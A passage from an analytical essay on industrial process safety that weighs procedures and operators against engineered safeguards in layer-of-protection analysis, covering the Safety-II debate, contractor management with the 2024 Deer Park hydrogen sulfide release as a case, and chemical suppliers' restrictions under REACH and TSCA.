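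Much of the variation probably comes from how the researchers defined their categories. If a designer leaves out a relief valve, one researcher may call it a design error and another a human error. Butikofer's category of personnel and maintenance failures could include both an operator who breaks a rule and a relief valve that corrodes because nobody inspected it. None of these percentages measures how often a safeguard worked.

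More recent work has used the hierarchy of controls. *An analysis of CSB investigation reports concerning the hierarchy of controls*, by Amyotte, Macdonald and Khan, examined 63 CSB reports, studies and bulletins and found over 200 examples of measures from the hierarchy, of which 36 percent concerned inherent safety. *CSB Investigation Reports and the Hierarchy of Controls* (Amyotte and Khan, 2018) repeated the exercise with 25 reports from December 2009 to May 2016.

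These studies count examples of safety measures, so a high percentage doesn't mean a high failure rate. Amyotte and Khan found that active engineered measures were especially common among efforts to limit damage, mainly because many plants have emergency alarms and fire suppression systems.

The causes in a report also depend on what investigators look for. Behm and Powell reviewed 249 workplace investigation reports, mostly about ordinary injuries, from seven organisations. According to ISHN, a trade magazine, they found that most safety professionals looked only at the incident itself. If a worker falls from a ladder while reaching an electrical panel, an investigator who does this may recommend ladder training without asking why the panel is out of reach.

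The CSB looks much further than this, but it judges safeguards by the hierarchy of controls. Its preference for relief valves and interlocks over procedures is therefore partly an assumption of its investigations, not independent evidence for the ranking.

### Equipment that failed in the same accidents

Engineered safeguards failed in these accidents too. Piper Alpha's fire pumps normally started automatically. According to Road Safety Education Victoria's *Piper Alpha drilling platform explosion*, a procedure required the crew to switch them to manual whenever divers were in the water. The explosion destroyed the controls, and nobody could start the pumps.

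At Illiopolis, the water spray system over the reactors did not activate, and CSB couldn't find out why. Employees had expected it to prevent or limit an explosion. CSB thinks the system probably wouldn't have prevented this explosion even if it had worked, because the building was enclosed and vinyl chloride barely dissolves in water.

At Toledo, one of the fuel gas drum's two level meters was calibrated for a denser liquid. It read too low when the drum filled with naphtha, so the level never appeared to reach the highest alarm point. A relief valve also contributed to that morning's leak by chattering (opening and closing rapidly).

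Poor maintenance and testing can also disable equipment, as with the corroded chlorine valves that Lay and colleagues describe and the unlocked test lever at Buncefield. Many of these failures began with something people did or neglected to do. They are a reason to give less credit to badly maintained equipment, but they don't make procedures more reliable.

The accidents suggest that a rule against a dangerous action gives little protection if the person taking it doesn't realise that the rule applies. The crew on Piper Alpha didn't know that the relief valve was missing, the operator at Illiopolis didn't know which reactor he was under, and the supervisor at Geismar didn't know that the reboiler contained propane. By contrast, a working relief valve on the Geismar reboiler would have opened as the pressure rose, whatever the supervisor believed was inside.

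## Judging the case that procedures and people are ranked too low

The operator at Illiopolis who connected the air hose was working around what looked like a faulty valve. Workers make adjustments like this every day, usually without harm. Researchers in resilience engineering argue that analysts who study only the failures misjudge both people and rules. Erik Hollnagel, a leading figure in the field, calls the conventional approach Safety-I and the alternative Safety-II.

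### Why most work goes well

The argument starts from the difference between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, give the example of a hospital guideline on headaches that runs to fifty pages or more. If emergency staff read and applied all of it for every patient with a headache, they would have almost no time to treat anyone.

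*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a similar gap in aircraft maintenance. Mechanics may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with several faults for its next flight, without the right tools or parts. Their supervisors take a signature on the job sheet to mean that the mechanics followed the procedure, but to the mechanics it means that they got the job done despite the shortages.

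Hollnagel and colleagues then argue that most work succeeds because of such adjustments. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 times, safety managers rarely ask why it went right the other 9,999. Dekker points to US Navy aircraft carriers, which have a remarkable safety record even though their crews learned to operate heavier new aircraft with no manual for fitting them into existing routines.

On this view, an analyst who treats people mainly as a source of error misses most of what they do. Hollnagel and colleagues say conventional analysis assumes that a system can be divided into parts and that each part either works or fails. They accept the second assumption for equipment but reject it for people. LOPA relies on both. Suppose the operator at the overfilled tank can't fully close the inlet valve, but slows the flow and phones the pipeline company, which stops its pumps just in time. An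 analyst estimating the PFD for "operator closes valve" would count this as a failure.

The last part of the argument is that extra safeguards can do harm. Dekker and Pitzer (2016) write that defences create new vulnerabilities by interacting in unexpected ways. At Illiopolis, the interlock on the reactor valves would have blocked an emergency transfer, so the plant's owner added the air hose that was later used to bypass the interlock. Automation can also leave operators with the hardest tasks, because they have to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Rozzi (2015) lists operator confusion and new paths to failure as side effects.

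Operators may also lose skill if a machine does the job for them. The calculation method that Bridges and colleagues use for alarm responses gives a rough idea of the effect. It puts the failure probability at 0.088 for an operator who practises once a year and about 0.35 for one who practises once in ten years. Suppose a plant installs a trip with a PFD of 0.1 and lets practice fall from once a year to once in ten years. The chance that both the trip and the operator fail is then 0.1 × 0.35, or 0.035. Compared with the 0.088 for the practised operator alone, the risk has fallen by a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of ten expected if the operator had kept practising yearly.

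In situations the trip can't handle, the operator is now four times as likely to fail as before. If such situations made up more than about one in six of the events that need a response, the plant would be less safe than without the trip. The plant could avoid this by keeping the operator in practice.

### Two models of rules

Hale and Borys (*Working to rule, or working safely?*, 2013) reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two models of what rules are for. The table follows a summary of their work by Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, 2022).

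| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Managers and outside experts | Operators, from experience |
| What a departure from them means | Bad behaviour to suppress | Often a necessary adjustment |
| When they change | After an accident or a major change in the work | Continuously |
| Strength | Regulators can check them and novices can follow them | They fit local conditions |
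| Weakness | They drift away from real work, and the rule book grows with each exception | Outsiders can't easily see them or check them for risks |

An analyst can give credit in LOPA only for rules of the first kind. An unwritten routine that an experienced shift has worked out may be safer than the official procedure and still not qualify, because it can't be audited.

Dekker argues that neither strict compliance nor free adaptation is safe by itself. In 1949, firefighters at Mann Gulch in Montana died after following a rule to carry their tools everywhere. In 1998, the crew of an airliner near Halifax, Canada, found smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot suggested a rapid descent, but the captain insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board.

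The crew didn't know how much time they had, or whether they could land safely without dumping fuel. If they had skipped the checklists and crashed on the runway, people could have blamed them for breaking the rules. Dekker calls this a double bind. If an organisation presses harder for compliance, more people will stick to a procedure that no longer fits, but if it gives them more freedom without training their judgement, more of their improvisations will fail.

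### Two claims that people often confuse

Critics of the usual ranking may be claiming that people contribute more to safety than LOPA shows, or that written procedures deserve more credit. The first claim can be true without the second, and some of the evidence for the first counts against the second.

Suppose an alarm sounds 100 times. In 80 cases the written response fits the situation, and the operators follow it successfully. In the other 20 it doesn't fit, so the operators improvise and succeed in 15. They fail 5 times in total, which would support a PFD of about 0.05. If they had always followed the procedure, they would have failed 20 times. An analyst who credited the procedure with the operators' success would therefore understate its failure rate by a factor of four, and a manager who then enforced it strictly would make the plant less safe.

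Supporters of Safety-II mostly make the first claim. Dekker, in *Employees*, wants safety professionals to see people as "a solution to harness", and lists procedures among the ways companies try to control them. It would be odd to cite this work to support giving a rule book more credit.

LOPA also includes more of people's contribution than its layers suggest. It gives tenfold credit for an alarm response, but operators' everyday corrections can also lower the frequency of initiating events. If operators notice a sticking valve and free it before a transfer, the site will record fewer failed transfers, and an analyst who uses those records will start from a lower frequency. Such corrections can also hide a weakness, as they did with the sticking gauge at Buncefield.

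### What studies of rule-breaking show

Dekker cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' deviation from procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. That doesn't show that deviation is dangerous unless pilots deviate less often on flights that end safely. By the same reasoning, finding many deviations in successful work doesn't show that they caused the success. To learn whether adapting procedures helps, researchers have to examine the effect of each deviation.

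Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people and collected 33 situations in which following the rules conflicted with another goal, such as productivity. The squadron had found a workaround for 22 of them. Some were harmless, such as a single document with links to all the rules that crews had to carry on their tablets. Twelve of the workarounds broke a rule or guideline, and the squadron hid seven of these from the rest of the organisation.

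Of the 22 workarounds, 19 improved productivity. Four made the work safer and four made it slightly riskier. Three of the four riskier ones broke a rule, compared with one or two of the four safer ones (the paper gives both figures). The squadron had checked only one of the 22 for new risks.

The researchers based these ratings on what members told them, not on measured outcomes, and chose the squadron because it seemed good at finding such solutions. Even so, the workarounds mainly helped people get more done. The study supports the claim that rules often fit badly but gives little reason to think that adaptation usually makes work safer.

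Other studies also find that good workers break rules. The Government of Alberta's *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules* reports that workers in its test group deliberately departed from procedures very often, although most were highly motivated to work safely. Blaming them would therefore leave many of the causes of these departures in place.

A site also cannot rely on asking people whether its procedures are good. *Bending the rules* refers to field research in the North Sea oil industry in which people's opinions of their procedures were a poor guide to whether there were problems. Those procedures were already of high quality, so the result may not hold where procedures are worse.

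### The hierarchy of controls in hospitals

Hospitals have adopted the hierarchy of controls from industry, and some researchers think it fits them badly. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams in four British hospitals after the teams had used formal methods to look for hazards before anyone came to harm. By the NIOSH ranking, 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution, which replaced several types of pump for preventing blood clots with a standard one.

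One explanation is that hospital staff choose weak measures. Liberati and colleagues suspect instead that the ranking is wrong for hospitals, for three reasons:

- It puts very different measures in one category. Training can mean a lecture or a realistic team simulation, and the 35 administrative measures included a trolley that kept equipment for treating sepsis within reach.
- It ignores whether a measure suits the hazard. If staff don't know how to do a procedure, teaching them may help more than new equipment.
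- It leaves out what makes a measure last, such as support from managers and respected clinicians.

They conclude that simply applying the hierarchy to hospitals "lacks validity and usefulness". Their data can't support a conclusion that strong, because they counted the measures teams planned but didn't test whether any of them worked. A list with 35 administrative measures could equally reflect good choices or poor ones.

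Their second point is sound, but it applies less to LOPA than to a simple ranking. An analyst using LOPA asks whether a measure can stop a particular accident, and rejects a relief valve if the danger is an overflow. At Toledo, reviewers mistakenly credited a valve that didn't suit the hazard. The first point is also partly valid in industry, where "procedure" can mean a poster or a drilled response with a time limit. Analysts using LOPA credit the drilled response but not the poster.

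English hospitals still use the hierarchy. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a national training programme that taught patient safety specialists to choose between measures with the hierarchy, and 483 people completed the course.

A better test of the ranking would be to give similar hospitals different remedies for the same hazard and count the failures. For example, staff sometimes connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine. Some hospitals could require staff to check every connection, while others could use feeding-tube connectors that don't fit medicine lines. If the policy failed one time in ten and the connectors one time in a hundred, about 100 demands on each would probably be enough to show the difference. Counting the demands would be the hard part, because a nurse who picks up the wrong tube and notices in time may not report it.

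### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel but rejects Safety-II. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) calls Safety-I a caricature. Hollnagel describes it as mainly a reaction to accidents, whereas engineers have long tried to prevent accidents before they happen. LOPA is an example. Leveson adds that engineers keep people in automated systems because people can deal with the unexpected.

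A more serious objection is that people can learn the wrong lesson from success, for example that a skipped step was unnecessary. Leveson describes a nurse who had never given a certain drug before surgery, with no ill effects. Then the hospital introduced a new operation that required the drug. Nobody told the nurse, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. A study of the nurse's earlier successes would have found nothing wrong.

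However, Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine the two approaches and keep many existing methods, rather than learn only from success. Leveson's criticism applies better to some of the stronger statements in Hollnagel's books, such as the claim that making things go right matters more than preventing them from going wrong. As Leveson points out, a chemical plant can meet its daily production quota while polluting its surroundings.

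Leveson also argues that people can adapt only if the system's design lets them. They need to know that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some means of acting on it. The operators at Toledo had too many alarms to pick out the important ones. Their drain was also too small for the flow, and more freedom to improvise would not have fixed that.

This leads Leveson to an order of preference much like the hierarchy of controls. For the tubing problem, Leveson prefers connectors that can't be joined wrongly over a policy, which would reduce the mistakes but probably not eliminate them. But Leveson does not defend LOPA's arithmetic. In complex systems, Leveson says, many accidents result from interactions between parts that each work as intended, and the accuracy of calculated probabilities is controversial. Leveson's main evidence for systems engineering is aviation's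 safety record, but that record has many causes.

### Cooper's reply

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) reports finding no peer-reviewed study showing that Safety-II and related approaches reduce accidents or injuries, and says they offer few practical methods of their own. Specialists have also known about the gap between planned and actual work since the 1960s, and have used task analysis to study it. Lay and colleagues allow for this gap in their guidance on emergency procedures, where they tell teams to verify that a procedure matches what operators do.

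Cooper also objects to the emphasis on how often things go right, because a high success rate can still mean far too many accidents if people do the task often enough. The United States had about 125 million workers in 2019, and 5,333 of them died from injuries at work. If 99.9 percent had survived the year, 125,000 would have died.

Cooper uses deep-sea fishing as a direct comparison, because skippers make their own decisions and keep fishing as conditions worsen. Cooper cites research that puts the risk of a fatal event at close to one in a hundred per exposure when people decide without constraints. Other research found that fatal incident rates halved where the industry had formal safety structures.

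Cooper calls this the clearest view yet of the two philosophies in action, but it is a weak test because few supporters of Safety-II would recommend leaving a skipper to decide alone despite a financial reason to stay at sea. Cooper also doesn't say how much of the improvement came from rules rather than equipment or training. Even if rules produced all of it, halving the rate would earn them a credit of two, well short of the ten that LOPA requires of a protection layer.

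The lack of evidence that Safety-II works is a good reason not to replace existing safeguards with it. But it doesn't show that people's adjustments are unimportant. Those adjustments could prevent many accidents even if nobody has found a programme that improves them.

### Why adaptability earns no PFD

A site can test a relief valve or a practised alarm response because it knows what event requires the safeguard and what counts as success. Adaptability matters most in situations nobody has described, so the site can't know in advance what to test.

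Surprise exercises can help a little. If operators in a simulator handled 59 unannounced faults without a failure, the result would support a failure probability below 0.05 for faults of that kind. It would be much weaker evidence about an unfamiliar fault that the instructors hadn't thought of. Dekker wants organisations to train people to adapt, but acknowledges that how to do so "remains elusive".

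Leaving operators' adaptability out of the calculation may overstate the risk, though probably not by much. The calculated frequency of an accident at the overfilled tank, with both the alarm response and the trip failing, was 0.0001 a year. If the operators improvised a way to stop the overflow one time in three, the frequency would fall to about 0.00007 a year, a difference too small to matter in a method as coarse as LOPA. To earn a credit of ten, they would have to succeed nine times in ten, just after the same shift had failed to answer the alarm.

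The case for ranking people higher is stronger when the work varies more. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves say that the need for adjustments will be small in "tractable and well-engineered systems", and give manufacturing as an example. A steady transfer into a tank fits that description. A start-up after major repairs may not, and most major process accidents happen during such abnormal operations. Operators may well be the best safeguard at those times, but the analyst still can't tell how often they will succeed.

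### What each side would change

Suppose operators at the tank are required to compare two gauges before each transfer, but skip the comparison 30 percent of the time because the second gauge is a long walk away. A manager who follows Model 1 would retrain them or threaten penalties. Dekker would first find out why they skip it, then help them learn to judge when a departure from procedure is safe. One airline researcher, for example, proposed teaching pilots which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded.

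In a companion paper, Hale and Borys (2013) propose combining the two models. Operators would help write the rules, and supervisors would regularly discuss with them whether the rules still fit. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues would let people depart from a rule openly, then review the decision. Norsk Industri, the Norwegian industry federation, is stricter. In *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done”*, it tells workers to follow the rule and to speak up if they can't.

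Leveson would change the design, perhaps by showing both gauge readings in the control room and sounding an alarm if they differ. Cooper would keep counting injuries and near misses, and would want a field experiment before any company adopted a new approach.

These proposals are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Talking to the operators would reveal the long walk, which an engineer could then remove by bringing the second reading into the control room. Suppose the operators then skipped the comparison only 2 percent of the time. With the error rate from the earlier calculation of skipped checks, the check would fail about 3 percent of the time instead of 31 percent. If site records confirmed this, and the check was independent of everything else in the scenario, an analyst could give it a PFD of 0.1, where it had previously received no credit.

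## Relying on a contractor's procedures

A plant can change how its own operators work, but it often depends on another company's employees for repairs. *Guidance on Contractor Management* (2020), from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, describes turnarounds, when a site shuts down equipment for maintenance. The site's owner, or host, hires specialist firms, which bring in many workers for short periods. These workers may not know the site, and many of their tasks are not routine. The host is still responsible for the hazard, but some of the safeguards are now rules that another firm's workers have to follow.

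### Who has to do what

Paragraph (h) of the US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, divides the duties between the two companies. It covers contractors who do maintenance, turnaround, renovation or specialty work on or next to a hazardous process, but not incidental services such as cleaning and catering. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets out these duties:

| Step | Host | Contractor |
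|---|---|---|
| Selection | Evaluates the firm's safety record and programmes | |
| Hazard information | Tells the firm about known fire, explosion and toxic hazards, and explains the emergency plan | Instructs each worker in both |
| Work rules | Develops safe practices for jobs such as opening pipes, and controls who enters | Trains each worker and makes sure they follow the site's rules |
| Checking | Periodically evaluates the firm's performance and logs its workers' injuries | Documents that workers understood their training, and reports hazards it finds or creates |

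The host gives the hazard information to the contracting firm, which passes it on to the workers. So a host could arguably meet these duties without speaking to the person who opens the pipe.

Britain's COMAH regulations require a site's operator to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. According to HSE's *Human Factors Delivery Guide* (2022), if those measures rely on people, the operator should treat human reliability as rigorously as engineering. The guide makes no exception there for contractors' staff.

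The oil industry's guidance, IOGP's *HSE management guidelines for working together in a contract environment*, also covers whose management system governs the work. In one contract mode, the contractor's workers follow the client's system under the client's supervision. In another, the contractor supervises them under its own system, and the client verifies that this system works and is compatible with the client's.

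Suppose the owner of the overfilled tank hires a firm to replace the inlet valve. The owner checks the firm's record and explains what the pipe contains. The two companies then agree on whose procedure to use to isolate the pipe. Otherwise, if the owner's procedure requires the crew to lock the valves and the contractor's leaves this to the operator, the crew and the operator may each assume the other has done it. Once the pipe is isolated and drained, the operator issues a permit, and the contractor's foreman briefs and supervises the crew. Someone from the owner's staff should also watch part of the job, because a signed permit doesn't show how the crew is working.

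### Why the extra company matters

At the tank, a warning about the pipe's contents passes from the operator to the foreman and from the foreman to the crew. If each handover fails one time in twenty, the warning doesn't reach the crew about 10 percent of the time. That is nearly all the failure that a PFD of 0.1 allows, before counting any mistakes in the work itself. If the contractor hires a subcontractor with its own foreman, a third handover raises the figure to 14 percent.

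Subcontracting also makes checking less direct. HSE's *Contractors and subcontractors* advises the person responsible for a site to check subcontractors "through the contractor". It mentions that some employers inspect contractors' vehicles themselves, while others ask for a mechanic's report. A report is easier to collect, but the employer has to trust the mechanic and assume nothing has changed since the inspection.

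The way contractors are paid can also discourage them from following the rules. ConocoPhillips' *Site working conditions for contractors*, for a site at Teesside in England, requires contractors to cover the cost of complying within the agreed price. Suppose a crew of four has to wait 45 minutes for an operator. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for the three hours of lost labour, whereas under an hourly contract the host would pay. A fixed-price contractor therefore has a reason to start without the operator, but we can't infer from this incentive how often crews actually do so.

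### Whether hosts can pick out the safe firms

Many hosts screen contractors before letting them bid, a step the industry calls prequalification. IOGP's *Capability Assessment* (2021) describes a standard questionnaire with a scoring system and an audit checklist.

Past injury rates are a poor guide to how safe a small firm is. Wilbanks, in *Contractor Safety Prequalification*, points out that one injury in a year gives a firm with 10 workers a rate of 10 per 100 workers. A year without injuries is also weak evidence. A 10-worker firm with a true rate of 3 per 100 has a 74 percent chance of such a year, and one with twice that rate still has a 55 percent chance.

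Questionnaires about how a firm manages safety seem to do somewhat better. *Testing the associations between leading and lagging indicators* (Manjourides and Dennerlein, 2019) analysed data on 2,148 construction contractors from a commercial prequalification service. One set of 17 questions covered management systems, such as whether the firm had a full-time safety manager. Among firms with injuries, each extra point on this set was associated with a 9 percent lower injury rate, or 5 percent after adjusting for the firm's trade and its other answers. The number of written safety programmes had no consistent association with injuries.

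At 5 percent a point, a firm with no points would have about 2.4 times the injury rate of a firm with all 17. Even the unadjusted figure gives a factor of only 5, which is less than the risk reduction from one protection layer. The firms also supplied most of the data, and Manjourides and Dennerlein suspect that some overstated their programmes and underreported their injuries.

A later study, *Associations between a safety prequalification survey and worker safety experiences* (Dennerlein, Weinstein and colleagues, 2020), tested a new 63-item questionnaire on 43 subcontractors at 24 building sites around Boston. Sites with higher average scores had fewer injuries that kept people from their normal work, but only after adjustment for factors such as the project's size and cost. The simple correlation was close to zero. A firm's score was unrelated to how its workers rated safety, and too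 few firms supplied injury data to test properly whether the score predicts injuries.

Dennerlein and colleagues suggest that the site matters more than the individual subcontractor. If so, a host may gain more from running its site well than from choosing between firms with similar scores. But their sample was small, and only about a third of the subcontractors they identified took part.

Both studies measured ordinary injuries on building sites, which are weak evidence about major process accidents. In *A Qualitative Study of Contractors Views on Prequalification*, Jones notes that little research exists on whether prequalification works. A good prequalification score may be a reason to hire a firm, but it doesn't justify assigning a PFD to anything the firm's workers do.

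### Deer Park, 2024

On 10 October 2024, contract workers at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened the wrong pipe and released about 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas. CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) explains how this happened.

The refinery had shut down and emptied its Sulfur Unit for a turnaround. The Amine Unit next to it had two identical sets of equipment, one shut down for maintenance and the other running. That morning, the refinery moved four boilermakers working for the contractor Repcon from the Sulfur Unit to the Amine Unit to remove 15 blinds (metal plates that block a pipe) from the equipment that was shut down.

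An operator walked the crew through the unit and showed that the pipes at the first 13 blinds were empty. The last two blinds were on pipes for acid gas, which is about 90 percent hydrogen sulfide. The operator put off checking those two pipes because he expected to be there when the crew opened them. He watched the crew remove 12 blinds, left to do other work, and went home at the end of his shift.

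That afternoon, two boilermakers went to remove Blind 407, one of the last two blinds. Its tag hung on a railing above the pipe, where they didn't see it. They looked instead for a red flange-locking device, which crews in the Sulfur Unit fitted over the bolts at each blind. They saw one on an identical pipe 5 feet away and began to unbolt that pipe, which was in use.

The contract workers were breathing supplied air and had taken off their gas detectors, as the refinery's policy allowed, so they didn't notice the first leak. Then the joint burst open, and one of them died while trying to escape. The gas also drifted into the Sulfur Unit, where it killed a worker from another contractor about 250 feet away. Thirteen more contract workers went to medical facilities, and emergency crews took nearly an hour to stop the release.

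The refinery had relied on several things that turned out to be false:

| What the refinery relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| A list, a sketch and a walkthrough would identify each blind | The sketch showed Blind 407 on a pipe connected to nothing, beside a blind that was really several yards away |
| The foreman would tell the crew that part of the unit was running | The boilermakers thought the whole unit was shut down for the turnaround |
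| The crew would wait for an operator before opening the acid gas pipes | The foreman thought an operator had to attend only the first opening that morning |
| Someone had assessed the danger to workers nearby | The permit indicated this, but nobody had filled in the assessment form |

The boilermakers believed that every pipe around them was empty, so they had little reason to make careful use of the sketch, the walkthrough, the tag, the foreman's briefing or the operator's attendance. An analyst could have listed these as five safeguards. Some of the refinery's operators had seen this danger, and one told CSB that borrowing turnaround workers for jobs on running units was "a terrible idea".

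All the people killed or taken for treatment worked for contractors, but 1,729 of the 1,981 people on site that day worked for companies other than the refinery's, so this doesn't show that contractors faced a higher risk than the refinery's own staff. A fair comparison needs injuries per hour worked for both groups. US law requires a log of contractors' injuries, but the host company would also have to record their hours.

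### The check that was missing

Before the first 13 removals, the operator had opened drains and read pressure gauges. At Blind 407, the same checks on the intended pipe would have correctly shown that it was empty, but the crew could still have opened the pipe beside it. Preventing that required a check at the joint the crew was about to unbolt.

The refinery already had such a check for cutting pipes. The crew put orange tape where they understood the cut should be, and an operator and a crew member signed it before the work could start. The CSB thinks a similar rule for opening joints might have prevented the accident. The refinery has since adopted one, which requires the equipment's owner and the worker who will remove the blind to sign a tag hung on the blind before the refinery issues the permit.

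An operator at the pipe would probably have caught the mistake as well. The refinery's own procedures required separate permits for jobs with different hazards, so the acid gas blinds should have had their own permit. CSB believes a separate permit would probably have brought an operator back before the crew opened the pipe.

Tags failed in other ways in two accidents in 2025. At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, the tag was next to the right joint, but the contract workers had no training in the site's tagging system and opened a different joint, starting a fire that burned for three days. At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, operations staff isolated and tagged the wrong device. The contractors followed their paperwork and opened a different device, which was full of liquid chlorine. In both cases, operations staff and contractors would probably have noticed the confusion if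 they had gone to the equipment together to sign a tag.

CSB recommends an industry standard for marking equipment and points to other fields that have one. Hospitals in a project to prevent surgery on the wrong part of the body reduced the share of cases with identifiable risks by 46 to 63 percent, depending on the stage of care. That is a two- or threefold reduction in risky cases, rather than in wrong operations. CSB also cites a 99 percent chance of avoiding an incident for people who call the US "811" service before digging so that utilities can mark buried lines. Without the figure for people who don't call, we can't tell how much the marking helps. Neither result would support crediting a tag with a tenfold reduction in risk.

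### What a host could show

Suppose contract crews at a refinery open 500 joints a year beside running equipment and choose the wrong joint once in 1,000 times. They would open a live pipe about once every two years. If a signed tag caught nine in ten of these mistakes, they would open one about once every twenty years.

To claim that credit, the host needs to know how often crews skip the check and how often the check misses a mistake. If crews skip it 5 percent of the time and it misses 5 percent of mistakes when they do it, the check fails 9.75 percent of the time, which is just under a PFD of 0.1.

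Unannounced inspections can measure the first figure. An inspector would check that the joint has a tag with both signatures, and ask the worker what is in that pipe and the one beside it. The second figure needs a different test, because correctly placed tags don't show whether the signers would catch a mistake. The host could hang some tags on the wrong joints in a unit that is completely shut down and see whether the people signing them notice. If there were no failures, 59 inspections would support the first 5 percent figure at 95 percent confidence, and 59 tests would do the same for the second.

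The two signatures also have to come from independent judgements, so the worker should use a clear drawing to find the joint before seeing the tag.

The inspections and tests should cover night shifts, subcontractors and people who have just moved from another unit, and the host would need to repeat them for each new contractor. The host would also have to keep checking. The Deer Park refinery had set up permit audits after finding that completed permits didn't match its procedures, but it didn't carry out the audits as planned.

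The contract can help by giving the host's inspectors access to the work and paying the crew for time spent waiting for an operator. Some protection doesn't depend on the crew. CSB notes that the refinery could have postponed the work in the Amine Unit until the turnaround was over. The boilermakers might still have opened the wrong pipe, but the turnaround crews would no longer have been working downwind.

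## Relying on customers to follow a supplier's restrictions

The refinery at Deer Park could have sent an operator to watch the contractors, because they were working on its own site. A chemical supplier can rarely do this after selling a product. It may argue that a toxic solvent is safe when used with the ventilation running, but the people who switch on the ventilation work for the customer, or for someone who bought the solvent from the customer.

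### From a label to a drum that prevents misuse

Suppose a company sells such a solvent in drums to 200 workshops. The vapour can kill a person in a closed room, so the company forbids customers to use it without extraction ventilation. It can support this restriction in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Tool | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Label and safety data sheet | Users can learn the hazard and the precautions | Nobody reads it, or the workshop has no ventilation |
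| Contract term | The supplier may act on a breach | The supplier never hears of the breach, or the buyer resells the drum |
| Customer assessment and site visit | The supplier sees whether the ventilation exists and works | Staff switch it on for the visit |
| Refusal to supply | A customer who misuses the solvent gets no more of it | The customer has stock or finds another supplier |
| Change to the product or packaging | Misuse becomes difficult, whatever the user intends | Someone pours the solvent into another container |

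A safety data sheet is a standard document that describes a chemical's hazards and how to handle it. Like the sign at the tank, it works only if people read and follow it.

Refusal to supply is much stronger, but the supplier can refuse only after it finds misuse. Suppose the company visits each workshop once every four years, and a visit detects existing misuse half the time. The chance of catching an offender in any year is one in eight, so an offender continues for about eight years on average. With yearly unannounced visits that detect misuse nine times in ten, the average falls to just over a year. Even after the company stops supplying it, the workshop may have several months' stock left.

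Packaging can come close to an engineered control. The company could fit its drums with a coupling that connects only to an enclosed cleaning machine. US regulators took a similar approach with the weedkiller paraquat, which has killed people who drank it from soft-drink bottles. They require manufacturers to sell small quantities in containers that empty only into application equipment.

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the chemical industry began in Canada in 1985, calls for companies to use several of these tools. It includes product stewardship, which means taking responsibility for a product's safety after it leaves the factory. An early American code under the programme required members to work with customers who handled a product badly, and to consider ending sales if those customers didn't improve. Membership shows that a supplier has promised to do this. To judge the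 effect on customers, an analyst would need to know how many the supplier visited, how many were misusing the product, and how many it stopped supplying.

### Uses advised against in the EU

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, makes some of these steps compulsory. A supplier must list on the safety data sheet any uses it advises against. For many hazardous substances, it must also attach exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions for safe use, such as the ventilation needed and how long a task may last.

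The customer must then check that its own use fits the scenario. If it doesn't, the customer can apply stricter conditions, prepare its own chemical safety report, or ask the supplier to cover the use, according to HSE Blog's *REACH Regulation* (2026). A customer can generally prepare its own report even for a use the supplier advises against, so "advised against" is a warning that makes the customer responsible for showing that the use is safe. The EU bans uses through separate procedures.

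Inspections show that compliance with these duties is patchy. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reports in *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published* (2013) that 67 percent of 1,181 inspected companies, mainly firms that mix chemicals into products, broke at least one provision of REACH or of the EU's labelling rules.

The 67 percent is the share of companies that broke at least one duty, not the failure rate of any particular restriction. If each company had ten duties and a 90 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, 65 percent of companies would break at least one. The 67 percent could therefore reflect a failure rate of about one in ten for each duty, or much worse compliance with a few of them.

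In a later project on exposure scenarios and the safety measures in them, inspectors reported 296 infringements and took 665 enforcement measures, according to ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers*. Verbal or written advice made up 69 percent of the measures, and fines 4 percent. Advice may be enough for a company that misunderstood its duties, but it gives a company that saves money by ignoring them little reason to change. ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) warns that the results may not represent the whole European market.

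The instructions may also be wrong. Inspectors in a more recent project checked 2,528 safety data sheets, and one in three failed (Iqbal, *1 in 3 EU Safety Data Sheets Failed ECHA's Compliance Check*, 2026). Some faults, such as missing data on nanomaterials, might not affect how a customer handles the product. But if one sheet in ten left out the need for ventilation, the solvent company's restriction would fail at least one time in ten, even if every workshop followed its sheet exactly.

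None of these figures measures how often customers follow a correct sheet. Inspections planned for 2027 should come closer, because inspectors will check whether workplaces apply the recommended measures. The results are due in 2028, according to Freyr Solutions' *ECHA announces next EU-wide REACH enforcement project focused on worker chemical safety*.

### How much protective equipment the EPA may assume

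Regulators face the same lack of data when they decide whether to allow a product at all. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determines whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" in the ways people make and use it. If it does, the agency must restrict it. The EPA's finding can depend on whether it assumes that workers wear respirators and gloves.

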